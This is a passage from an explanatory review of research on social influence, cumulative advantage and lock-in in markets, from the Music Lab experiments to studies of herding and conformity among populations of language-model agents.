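Quality, measured by a song's popularity in the independent world, clearly mattered in Music Lab, although people sometimes cite the experiment as proof that hits are random. Salganik and colleagues wrote, "The best songs rarely did poorly, and the worst rarely did well", but almost any other result was possible. Averaging a song's rank over the eight influence worlds removes much of the luck, and these averages had a correlation of 0.93 between experiments 1 and 2.

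Luck mattered much more within a single world. Watts gave examples in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, a 2007 article for the New York Times Magazine. A song among the five best had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five, compared with 10% if quality were irrelevant. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th in quality but came first in one influence world and 40th in another.

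The best songs had the least predictable market shares. If luck can halve or double a song's downloads, a song that would normally get 8% of the market could finish with anything from 4% to 16%, whereas one that would normally get 0.5% could finish only between 0.25% and 1%. Middling songs, however, had the least predictable ranks. The song with 8% stays near the top even in a bad run, because few others reach 4%. Middling songs have nearly equal shares, and the average song in experiment 2 had only 21 downloads per world, so a few more or fewer could move a middling song many places.

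Salganik and Watts also tested how well quality predicts market shares. A forecast that gave every song an equal share of downloads in an influence world from experiment 2 would assign 38.5% of downloads to the wrong songs. Using the shares from the independent world reduced this to 32.5%, an improvement of only 16%. I think this figure understates the role of quality, because the forecast kept the gaps between songs as small as they were without influence. A forecast with the same ranking but larger gaps would probably have done better.

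A market that is hard to predict in advance may become predictable once it is under way. Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, used the Music Lab data to derive a rule for identifying the eventual winner early in a run. They report considerable but not perfect success. The Pólya urn is similar, because its early draws provide a lot of information about where a run will settle.

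### How popularity affected listeners

Other people's choices could have changed which songs participants tried, or how much they liked the songs they heard. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) separated the decision to sample a song from the decision to download it, and found that social influence affected only sampling. MIT News reports that once people had sampled a song, they were about equally likely to download it in every world.

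The worst songs rarely did well. This may be because a high download count could get a song heard, but most listeners still had to like it before they downloaded it.

Krumme and colleagues also found that a song's place on the screen affected whether people played it. In experiment 2, popular songs were at the top of the list, and people may have started there. The ranked list can't explain the results of experiment 1, where the order was random and influence still raised the Gini index from 0.24 to about 0.34. But the larger effect in experiment 2 comes from an unknown mixture of copying and convenience. Participants were also slightly more likely to play the songs at the very bottom of the list, either to be different or because the end of a list is easy to notice.

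If luck affects success mainly by determining which songs people listen to, it should matter less when they listen to more songs. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with the ranked list and 2,930 new participants, who were older and more international. In the influence worlds, participants listened to an average of 7.2 songs, compared with 3.5 in experiment 2. Inequality was about as high as before, but unpredictability seemed lower. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. This is plausible, but the third experiment had only two influence worlds, so its measure of unpredictability comes from a single pair.

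### Turning the chart upside down

In these three experiments, any early lead came from real downloads, so better songs were more likely to have one. Salganik and Watts removed that link in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants. After a true ranking had emerged, they reversed the download counts, giving the most popular song the count of the least popular, the second the count of the 47th, and so on. They then showed new participants these false counts and added each new download accurately. Another world kept the true counts for comparison.

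For most songs, the false popularity became real. Songs that had been moved up stayed more popular than they would otherwise have been, and songs that had been moved down stayed less popular. But the very best songs, which the reversal had put at the bottom, recovered in the long run, so the ranking did not stay fully reversed. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* addresses questions such as whether other songs would also have recovered with more time.

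The reversal also weakened the relationship between quality and popularity and reduced total downloads. People who started with the songs at the top of the false chart probably heard more music they disliked, and some gave up.

The false counts gave some songs a head start. A very large difference in quality was enough to overcome it, but smaller differences mostly were not, at least while the experiment lasted. The size of the head start also varied, because the 24th and 25th songs only swapped places with each other, while the first and 48th swapped the top and bottom ranks.

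### One false upvote

Researchers have also given random advantages to competitors on real websites. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor did this with 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received a false upvote as soon as they appeared and 1,942 received a false downvote, while the other 95,290 were the control group.

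MIT News reports that the next person to see a falsely upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than a comment in the control group. In five months of data, a single false upvote raised the average final rating by 25%.

False downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted further downvotes, but also upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment deserved better. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the net effect as slightly positive and not statistically significant. Watts, commenting on the study, asked whether social feedback generally corrects bad luck but not good luck, or whether the result came from a habit of positive voting on this site.

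At least part of the false votes' effect came from changing people's opinions rather than attracting a different kind of voter. Taylor (2013) writes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the false votes drew more votes overall, but that he and his colleagues found little sign of a change in who voted. They found that the same groups of people voted more favourably.

False upvotes raised ratings for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT, general news or "fun". The economist Matthew Jackson suggested that subjective or emotional topics might be more prone to herding, but the experiment didn't test this.

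### Random gifts of money, ratings, awards and signatures

In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues gave advantages to randomly chosen recipients on four websites. Healy (2014) describes the experiments in detail in *Success breeds success up to a point*. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the team donated to 100 of 200 new, unfunded projects. On the review site Epinions, they took 305 unrated reviews that they considered very helpful and rated some of them "very helpful". On the petition site Change.org, they added 12 signatures to each of 100 petitions out of 200 new ones.

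The table shows the average number of later gains, not counting the gift itself:

| Later gains | Without the gift | With the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Donations on Kickstarter | 1.11 | 2.49 |
| Positive ratings on Epinions | 11.4 | 14.9 |
| Signatures on Change.org | 1.74 | 2.32 |

On Kickstarter, 70% of the projects with a gift attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of those without one. In the fourth experiment, a random subset of 521 Wikipedia editors, all from the most productive 1%, received awards. A month later, the editors in this subset had received noticeably more awards from other editors than the control group. The result for petitions was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

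Bigger gifts did not bring proportionate gains. In a second Kickstarter experiment, projects received nothing, one donation worth 1% of their goal, or four donations worth 4% in total. Another donor followed for 32% of the projects given nothing, 74% of those given one donation and 87% of those given four, and the difference between one donation and four was not significant. Yong (2014) reports a similar pattern on Epinions in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*, where four ratings had little more effect than one.

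These percentages allow a rough estimate of the feedback exponent β. If all the projects were equally appealing, going from one donor to four multiplied the arrival rate of the next donor by about 1.5, which implies a β of about 0.3. Linear feedback would have multiplied it by 4. If the projects differed in appeal as widely as the papers in the earlier citation example differed in quality, the implied β is about 0.6. But in that case, under linear feedback, 92% of the projects with four donors would be expected to attract another, which is not far from the observed 87%. So the experiment suggests sublinear feedback but doesn't rule out linear feedback.

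Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues give stronger evidence from a larger petition experiment in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016). They posted 400 petitions about economic inequality and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 initial signatures from volunteers who agreed with it. Petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more from people who signed only one petition, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. Nearly twelve times as many initial signatures brought only 1.7 times the gain, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2. It took about 150 initial signatures to produce one extra signature.

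When van de Rijt and colleagues included people who signed several petitions, the effect was no longer significant. One person had signed 321 of the 400 petitions, presumably without comparing how many signatures each one had.

The petition experiment deliberately left out an important source of feedback, the site's list of popular petitions. None of the gifts was large enough to put a petition on that list, so the experiment measured only the effect of seeing a higher count. In Music Lab, popularity mattered because it affected which songs people tried. Markets with bestseller lists, rankings or recommendations may therefore have much stronger feedback than these petitions did. If feedback were as weak everywhere as it was for the petitions, early luck would rarely matter for long, and the better competitor would usually win fairly soon.

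### Differences from larger markets

The decisions in these experiments were quick and low-stakes. In Music Lab, the median participant listened to one song and downloaded none, and a bad choice wasted a few minutes. A company choosing software has more reason to investigate, which should favour quality, but trying dozens of software products is harder than trying dozens of songs.

The markets were also small, and the first two Music Lab experiments lasted only 69 and 83 days. Inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the end, so more participants would probably not have changed them much. But the markets had no new songs, reviewers or advertisers. Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, where marketing and media attention add to it.

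Above all, the quality that Music Lab measured depends on the listeners' taste. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight influence worlds of experiment 2. In the third experiment, which had older listeners, it came fifth and sixth. The songs' results in one population were almost useless for predicting market shares in the other, reducing the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the other. Later experiments have replaced the human listeners with language models.

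A false download count does not improve a song, but early success in contests of ability, such as scientific careers, can also bring money, training and better colleagues, which may improve later work. Watts told Yong that the websites in the 2014 study were "rather simple and special" compared with the systems researchers really care about, and that giving randomly chosen people an early advantage in their careers would be impractical and unethical.

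## When early errors are corrected and when they lock in

When the experiment with the upside-down Music Lab chart ended, the very best songs had recovered, but the false ranking was still affecting most of the others. Arnout van de Rijt, a sociologist who worked on the random-gift experiments, argues in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that such errors usually correct themselves if people keep choosing. An inferior option's lead shrinks unless the next person is at least as likely to choose it as earlier people were. If 80% have chosen it and the next person has a 70% chance of doing so, its share will fall, even if its popularity has raised that chance far above what it would be on merit alone.

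### The influence curve

This condition is easiest to see on a graph of the influence curve, which plots the probability that the next person chooses the inferior option, A, against the share of earlier people who chose it. Where the curve is above the diagonal, A's share tends to rise, and where it is below, A's share tends to fall. Lock-in, a lasting majority for A, requires the curve to be above the diagonal somewhere to the right of 50%. Franchini also points out that a curve can slope upwards all the way, so that a larger share for A always makes the next person more likely to choose it, and still stay below the diagonal.

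In the equal Pólya urn, each side's chance of gaining the next ball equals its current share, so any share can persist. With β = 2 and a 10% edge for the better side, the weaker side's share tends to grow towards 100% once it is above 52.4%, because its chance of gaining the next ball is then higher than its share.

Van de Rijt gives an example in which only 15% of people would choose option A if they knew nothing about earlier choices, but 95% of the first choosers happen to pick it. If later people compromise between their own preferences and what they see, they might choose A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once this later group is as large as the first, A's overall share has fallen to 75%. The same compromise then gives 45%, so fewer than half of new choosers pick A.

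If the chance that the next person chooses A is always halfway between 15% and A's current share, the influence curve is a straight line that meets the diagonal at 15%. A's share therefore returns in the long run to 15%, the share it would have without influence. A loses its majority by the time the total number of choices is about five times the starting number, but its share doesn't fall to 16% until the total is about 6,400 times the starting number.

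### Earlier experiments on the same graph

Van de Rijt applied this test to experiments that people often cite as evidence of herding. In the best known, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line, after they had heard five to eight of his confederates give the same wrong answer. In another, by Goeree and colleagues, participants saw their own ball and all the earlier guesses, then guessed which of two urns the ball came from. Economic theory predicts an "information cascade" here. After several identical guesses, it is rational to ignore one's own ball and copy the others, so everyone may repeat an early mistake.

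| Experiment | Earlier support for the favoured option | Later choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| Asch, unanimous wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| Asch, one person answers correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
| Urn guesses, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| Urn guesses, smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Wine tainted with vinegar, against untainted wine | 88% | 17% |
| Kickstarter projects, four gifts against one | 80% | 66% |

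Support fell in every case. The urn result is particularly useful because the researchers paid participants for correct guesses and the theory predicted lock-in. Participants gave their own ball more weight than they should have under the theory, which let later participants recover from early mistakes. The Kickstarter comparison is weaker evidence because the projects were of similar quality, so there was no better option to recover. But van de Rijt adds that the gifts had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goals.

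In the reversed Music Lab chart, the false counts favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and its advantage shrank in all 20. Even the best song caught up with the worst one, with 75 downloads to 74 among the second half of participants in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

Van de Rijt also reanalysed the original Music Lab experiments by comparing the first half of each world's downloads with the second. In experiment 1, the average rank correlation between downloads and quality rose from 0.63 to 0.78. Samples of the same size from the independent world gave 0.79 for the second half, so the correction was almost complete. In experiment 2, which listed songs by popularity, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, short of the 0.75 in the independent samples. It fell slightly in one of that experiment's eight worlds.

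These results are compatible with the unpredictable market shares that Salganik and colleagues found, since songs can rank in the same order in two worlds while the top song's share differs greatly between them. Van de Rijt accepts that social influence exaggerates differences in quality, but claims that it rarely reverses their order for long.

### A run long enough to converge

None of those experiments lasted long enough to show where popularity would settle, so van de Rijt ran a larger one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. The 5,068 participants made seven choices between two options, including paintings, song fragments, wallpaper, fictional presidential candidates and environmental measures. He picked pairs that were hard to choose between, and the less popular option got 31% to 41% of the choices among participants who saw no counts.

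The main group saw how many earlier people had chosen each option, but the starting counts falsely showed 100 to 138 choices for the inferior option and 7 to 9 for the better one. The first 100 participants chose the inferior option about half the time. The next 100, who saw a smaller lead for it, chose it somewhat less often, and later participants preferred the better option on every question.

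Over the whole run, about 3,500 people in this group chose the inferior option 39% of the time on average, compared with 37% among those who saw no counts. A false lead of more than ten to one therefore had almost no lasting effect. This is strong evidence against lock-in on these seven questions, but most were matters of taste, and people may trust their own judgment less on other subjects.

### A jump at the halfway point

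Van de Rijt later helped to identify an important exception. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, proves that, under mild assumptions, a process can lock in if and only if its influence curve on the graph goes above the diagonal to the right of 50%. Since a few people will always choose the better option, the curve must come back below the diagonal before 100%, and A's share can settle where it crosses. Lock-in doesn't require false counts, because the inferior option can easily lead by chance after the first few choices.

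This test requires knowing the curve all the way from 50% to 100%. Their second theorem needs only its values near 50%. It uses two quantities:

- *d*, the quality gap, is the difference between the two options' chances when they are equally popular. If people then choose A 40% of the time and B 60%, *d* is 0.2.
- *M*, the marginal majority effect, is the jump in A's chance when it goes from just behind to just ahead.

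At a tie, A's chance is (1 − d)/2. Just past the tie, it is higher by half the jump, which makes it

(1 − d + M)/2

This is more than ½ whenever *M* is greater than *d*, so the curve is above the diagonal and lock-in is possible. With *d* = 0.2 and *M* = 0.3, A's chance is 55% as soon as it leads. If the size of the lead makes no further difference, A's share can settle at 55%, giving the inferior option a small but stable majority rather than the monopoly that superlinear feedback produces.

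A jump can occur if some people pick whichever option is ahead. If the rest would split 60–40 in favour of B regardless of the counts, the jump exceeds the quality gap when more than one person in six chooses this way.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues also derive a minimum probability of lock-in when *M* is greater than *d*:

2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M]

For *d* = 0.2 and *M* = 0.3, this is about 11%. Even when the condition holds, the inferior option may lose most of the time.

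### Lock-in without a jump

A smooth curve can also produce lock-in, but only if influence is strong. A common choice is the logistic curve

f(x) = 1 / (1 + [(1 + d)/(1 − d)] · e^(b(1 − 2x)))

where *x* is A's share so far and *b* sets the steepness. With a quality gap of 0.2, the next person's chance of choosing A is:

| A's share so far | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
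| 60% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 80% | 69% | 80% | 88% |
| 95% | 80% | 91% | 96% |

At *b* = 2, A's share falls from any starting point above 50%. At *b* = 3, the curve just touches the diagonal near 80%, and lock-in is possible when *b* is any higher. At *b* = 4, an option that gets past about 60% tends towards 96%, while one that stays below 60% tends towards 1%. With a smooth curve like this, one side or the other therefore ends up with a near-monopoly.

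The threshold depends on the quality gap. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021) applies the same curve to questions with a right answer. At a steepness of 3, a wrong majority can last if 40% of people would have been wrong on their own, but not if only 30% would. At a steepness of 4, it can last at 30% but not at 20%.

### Political opinions and factual questions

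Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the jump condition on van de Rijt's seven questions and on two experiments in which lock-in did occur.

In an experiment by Macy and colleagues (2019), American Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues. In eight parallel worlds of about 230 participants each, participants learned which party's supporters had agreed more so far, but not by how much. Two control worlds had no social influence. For 19 of the 20 statements, the party less inclined to agree in the control worlds ended up agreeing more in at least one parallel world, which counts here as lock-in.

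The design made correction unusually difficult. When participants can see the counts, each choice against the majority shrinks the lead the next person sees. In this experiment, the message stayed the same until the leader changed. A news story that reports who is ahead in the polls without giving the margin may have the same effect.

In laboratory sessions, Frey and van de Rijt asked people visual, art and geometry questions with two possible answers. Participants either answered independently or saw earlier participants' answers. For the 25 questions that most independent participants got right, the majority was correct in 179 of 200 cases when people answered independently and 160 of 200 when they saw earlier answers. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate on average but made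 majorities wrong more often. Copying a group that is usually right can help an individual, but it can also spread an early mistake through the whole group.

In an online experiment where some groups had 100 participants, early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, while those on difficult questions remained after 100 answers. People also seemed to trust larger counts more, since the estimated strength of influence was about 1.6 times as high for the second 50 participants as for the first 50.

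Influence sometimes made the groups more accurate. On questions that most people got wrong when answering alone, the majority in the 100-person groups was correct 30% of the time with influence and 9% without it. In terms of the influence curve, the groups that answered correctly had moved away from the more appealing answer, which was false. Groups can therefore be right when they lock in on a less popular option.

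Taken together, the three experiments fit the condition well:

| | Questions with lock-in in at least one run | Individual runs that ended in lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Jump larger than the quality gap | 28 of 29 | 103 of 280 |
| Jump no larger than the quality gap | 5 of 26 | 8 of 249 |

The formula for the minimum probability implied at least 32 lock-ins among the 280 runs, and the actual number was well above that. The size of the quality gap alone was a good guide to lock-in when the gap was very large or very small, but for gaps between 0.2 and 0.35 the size of the jump was also needed.

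The agreement is partly due to fitting, because Gelastopoulos and colleagues used the same data to estimate the jumps and to count the lock-ins. When they used separate data for the two, they found only moderate support. They also counted any majority for the inferior option at the end of a run as lock-in, and some of those majorities might have disappeared in a longer run. More than half of the questions that locked in came from the political experiment, where participants couldn't see how large a lead was.

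### How large a quality gap has to be

These findings explain why van de Rijt found only self-correction. The quality gaps on his seven questions ranged from about 0.19 to 0.38, and the largest jump was 0.17. His pairs were hard to choose between, but not hard enough for a jump of that size to cause lock-in.

Early errors therefore lock in easily when the quality gap is small, but rarely when it is large. The jump and the gap can't add up to more than 1, so the jump condition can't be met when the gap is above 0.5, which means people split more than 75–25 at equal popularity. Lock-in would then require a very steep curve, like the logistic one with a high *b*.

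A 10% edge in fitness gives the better of two equally popular competitors only 52.4% of choices, so *d* is about 0.05. Any jump larger than *d* makes lock-in possible. With a jump of 0.2, the weaker competitor gains a lasting majority at least 19% of the time. Under linear feedback without a jump, the better competitor would eventually win every time.

The jump seems to be larger when people are less confident in their own judgment. It was largest for the geometry questions, which required some expertise, and smaller for the visual ones. It also tended to be small for matters of taste, where the majority's choice tells people little about what they will like. Buyers who can't assess a technical product may behave more like the people answering geometry questions, although none of these experiments tested this.

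### When people never see the alternative

In the experiments where early errors were corrected, participants could always choose either option. Van de Rijt ran another version of his own experiment, with 550 participants, in which each person could choose only from the options picked by two randomly selected earlier participants, who could include the fictional ones behind the false lead. If both had picked the same option, the software automatically recorded it as the new participant's choice. Choices now locked in on the inferior option for two of the seven questions, the ones on the presidential candidates and the environmental measures.

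The influence curve explains why. If A's share is *x*, both earlier participants chose A with probability x², and they chose different options with probability 2x(1 − x). If people who see both options choose A with probability *p*, the next choice is A with probability

x² + 2x(1 − x)p

This is greater than *x* exactly when *p* is above ½. In the two cases of lock-in, *p* was 54% and 55%, compared with 40% and 31% among people who saw no counts.

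Restricted access also makes correction extremely slow when it does occur. Suppose A starts with 93% of choices and *p* stays at 40%. At first, only 13% of people see both options, so the better one has few chances to gain. According to the formula, it takes the lead only after the total number of choices has grown about 400,000-fold, compared with fivefold in van de Rijt's first example, where everyone saw both options. Few markets would last long enough for this correction to matter.

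Outside experiments, people often discover an option because someone they know has chosen it. Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025), in *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, measured this using 2016 data on more than a million Spotify users. They studied 1,521 artists who were neither superstars nor obscure, and 15.6 million cases in which someone a user followed had taken up an artist new to that user. They compared each of these users with others of similar taste who had not been exposed in this way.

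Exposure made users 3.6 times as likely to take up an artist within a week. The estimate was 9.6 times without matching users on taste, so much of the apparent influence came from people following others who already liked similar music. Adoption was still rare, at about one in 860 exposures. The effect was stronger for less well-known artists, which suggests that one benefit of popularity is that more people come across the music.

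Arvidsson and colleagues also simulated how such influence could change the ranking of artists. When people followed only others with identical tastes, even strong influence left the ranking close to what their preferences alone would have produced. Unexpected hits emerged only when people with partly overlapping tastes were connected, because they introduced each other to unfamiliar music that they were still willing to try. But the simulations assumed very strong influence. In the robustness checks, other people's choices had between 75% and 99% of the weight in each decision. The Spotify data don't show whether a worse artist can stay ahead of a better one.

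Van de Rijt's main experiment also lacked other sources of feedback. News coverage and limited shelf space can keep unpopular options out of sight, and friends or institutions may punish people who depart from the majority. A list sorted by popularity has a weaker effect, because neighbouring items are almost equally visible and a better one can move up one place at a time.

Network effects, which are important in technology markets, change the value of the options themselves. A messaging service, unlike a song, is more useful when more people are on it. A person who prefers the less popular service on its merits may therefore have good reason to choose the more popular one.

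## The same experiment with populations of AI agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 168,480 AI agents in place of people. The agents ran on 13 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On average, the AI crowds followed early choices more than the human crowds had, and they did not reliably correct early errors. The more capable models were less easily swayed.

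### Three kinds of world

The experiment used 48 new songs from the music generator Suno, so no model could have learned during training how popular they were. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one.

Every model had 17 separate worlds, in which all agents ran on that model:

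- **Independent:** one world of 1,440 agents, who saw the titles in random order and nothing about other agents' choices.
- **Weak influence:** eight worlds of 720 agents, who also saw how many recommendations each song had so far. The order was still random.
- **Strong influence:** eight worlds of 720 agents, who saw the same counts in a list with the most recommended song at the top.

As in Music Lab, a song's quality is measured by its popularity in the independent world. In this experiment, that popularity depended heavily on the title, because an agent could only recommend songs whose titles it had picked. A song with excellent lyrics and a dull title would score badly.

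### How far the crowds moved

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each influence world diverged from independent judgment with the formula

D = Σ p · ln(p/q)

where *p* is a song's share of recommendations in the influence world and *q* is its share in the independent world. D is zero if the shares are identical. Under strong influence, it averaged 1.19 across the 13 models, which means that a typical recommendation went to a song with about 3.3 times its independent share.

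The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Strong influence, which ranked the songs by popularity, raised divergence by about two thirds among the models but, as these ratios imply, nearly quadrupled it among people. One likely reason for the difference is that people strongly preferred songs near the top even when the order was random, while most models picked about equally from the whole list.

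Parallel worlds also ended up very different from each other. Under strong influence, a song's market share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds with the same model, which is more than the average share of 2.1%. Two random halves of the independent world differed by only 0.3 points.

### The first 30 agents

To test how much early choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues compared two predictors of a song's popularity: its share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents in its own world. The table shows the correlations, calculated without counting the first 30 agents' choices toward later popularity.

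| | Independent share, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent share, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The choices of the first 30 agents were a better predictor than those of 1,440 agents for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. Without influence, the larger group would be a far better guide, so this is strong evidence that early chance shaped the results. In the Gemma 3 4B worlds, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly.

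The comparison with people is less fair. Thirty agents could make up to 120 recommendations, but at Music Lab's average rates, 30 people would have made only about 35 to 45 downloads, spread over 48 songs. Counts this small are noisy, which lowers the human correlation for reasons unrelated to herding.

### No reliable correction

Hashemi and colleagues also applied van de Rijt's test, which compares how well choices agree with independent judgment in the first and second halves of a run. Agreement rose in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the AI populations, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

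The lack of change matters most for models such as Gemma 3 4B, whose rankings were far from independent judgment and stayed there. GPT-5's popularity ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with independent judgment, so there was less to correct. Hashemi and colleagues don't rule out correction in runs of more than 720 agents.

### Capability and reasoning

Five of the 13 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as much as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as much under strong influence. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also tended to diverge less, with a rank correlation of −0.55 under weak influence and −0.85 under strong influence.

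The three highest-scoring models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence, though all 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence. But Hashemi and colleagues found that lower susceptibility did not ensure self-correction.

The reasoning models also scored higher on the capability index, averaging 32 against 11 for the others, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning or general capability gives the protection. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Gemma 3 27B, which doesn't reason, deviated more from independent judgment than the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

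Newer models have since superseded several of those tested. GitHub (2026) recommends Claude Sonnet 5 as the replacement for Sonnet 4.6 in its coding assistant, and also offers Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 as available alongside the tested Haiku 4.5. Private DevOps reports that OpenAI is due to withdraw the August 2025 versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from its developer interface on December 11, 2026. If herding continues to decline with capability, current models should herd less on a task this simple, but a correlation across 13 models is weak evidence for this. Hashemi and colleagues expect the same decline, but warn that harder tasks and social pressure between agents could offset it.

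### Limits of the comparison

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results only as a rough benchmark. Their agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, recommended songs instead of downloading them, and had to examine exactly four songs. The task may therefore explain part of the difference between people and models, and only running the same experiment with people could show how much.

Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. Reducing the randomness of the non-reasoning models' answers did not make them herd less.

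Each population also ran on a single model, and personas may be a poor substitute for real differences in taste, so a population that mixed models might behave differently. Finally, the agents had no incentive to be right, and the task had no right answer. An agent that loses money by choosing a bad supplier may examine the alternatives more carefully.

### Opinions that groups can't leave

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured influence curves directly, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In a typical run, 50 agents each held one of two opinions. At every step, a randomly chosen agent saw the others' current opinions, then stated which one it now held.

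The agents' choices followed the same logistic curve that Frey and van de Rijt used for people, with the model's leaning towards one opinion replacing the quality gap. If the model has no leaning, either opinion can hold a lasting majority when the curve's steepness, *b*, is above 2. A stronger leaning raises that threshold.

By this condition, groups of agents could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the condition by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and it correctly predicted whether groups would recover on each pair. For example, Gemma 3 27B groups always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels.

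This is good evidence of lock-in, because the agents could change their minds at any time and did not. But a model's leaning does not measure quality. And because the agents had nothing to examine except each other's opinions, they had less reason to resist the majority than agents who had read the lyrics.

De Marzo and colleagues also found that larger models tend to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones in the same family, which seems to contradict the trend in the music experiment. Reasoning may explain the difference, since De Marzo and colleagues turned it off or set it to a minimum wherever a model offered it. In both experiments, though, the 27B version of Gemma 3 was more easily swayed than the 12B version.

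### Conventions and group size

In other experiments, agents have to agree, but it doesn't matter what they agree on. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and rewarded both if they named the same letter. The agents remembered only their last five games and did not know they belonged to a group. Even so, whole populations settled on one letter. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference.

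*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) varied group size in simulations based on each model's measured responses. In small groups, a word that gained an early lead by chance usually won. As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable. For one pair of words, the favoured word's chance of winning among GPT-4o agents rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. The group size at which the same word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

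The urn model also predicts that chance matters less when competitors start with large stakes. But in these groups, the word that always won was sometimes the one that individual agents had initially liked less. When the choice was between "her" and "his", large groups always settled on "her" with two models and on "his" with two others, although their agents' initial preferences were almost the same. So a market can produce the same winner every time it is rerun, which rules out luck, but this doesn't show that the choosers would have preferred that winner on their own.

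### When AI agents are the customers

If businesses let AI agents choose suppliers or products, an early lead could matter more than it does with human buyers, especially if the agents run on cheap models and can see what earlier agents chose. Hiding popularity counts and having each agent examine more options should both help the better product. The music experiment supports both measures, but only for songs.

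A product can also become dominant without herding if the agents share preferences. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, had 50 agents choose among 20 simulated trucking companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, before the agents had any record of each other's choices, 14 to 37 of the 50 had the same first choice. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had the same most common first choice when given the same 20 companies. Fifty orders from such agents are weaker evidence of quality than 50 orders from buyers who judge independently.

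This concentration then declined. The favourite ran out of trucks and raised its prices, so customers went elsewhere, including to companies with no reviews. The top three companies' share of first choices fell from 79% to about 42%. Showing the agents how popular each company was had no clear effect, but showing them how much capacity each had left reduced concentration by about a third. Demand would probably spread less among software companies, because one program can serve nearly every customer.

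Agents can also focus on the wrong attribute. In the simulated markets for expert services in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI customers chose mostly by price. Single experts attracted the great majority of them, although many experts were cheating their customers.

A company's market share may also change because the AI model its customers use has changed. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash that substantially redistributed sales among products. The update also switched the model's preference from products in the bottom row of the page to those in the top row. The products were the same, so the shifts in sales did not reflect a change in quality.

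These findings concern AI agents choosing among options, so they don't show whether the better of two competing AI systems would win. In the urn model, the choosers determine how strong the feedback is, while a competing system's ability is part of its fitness.

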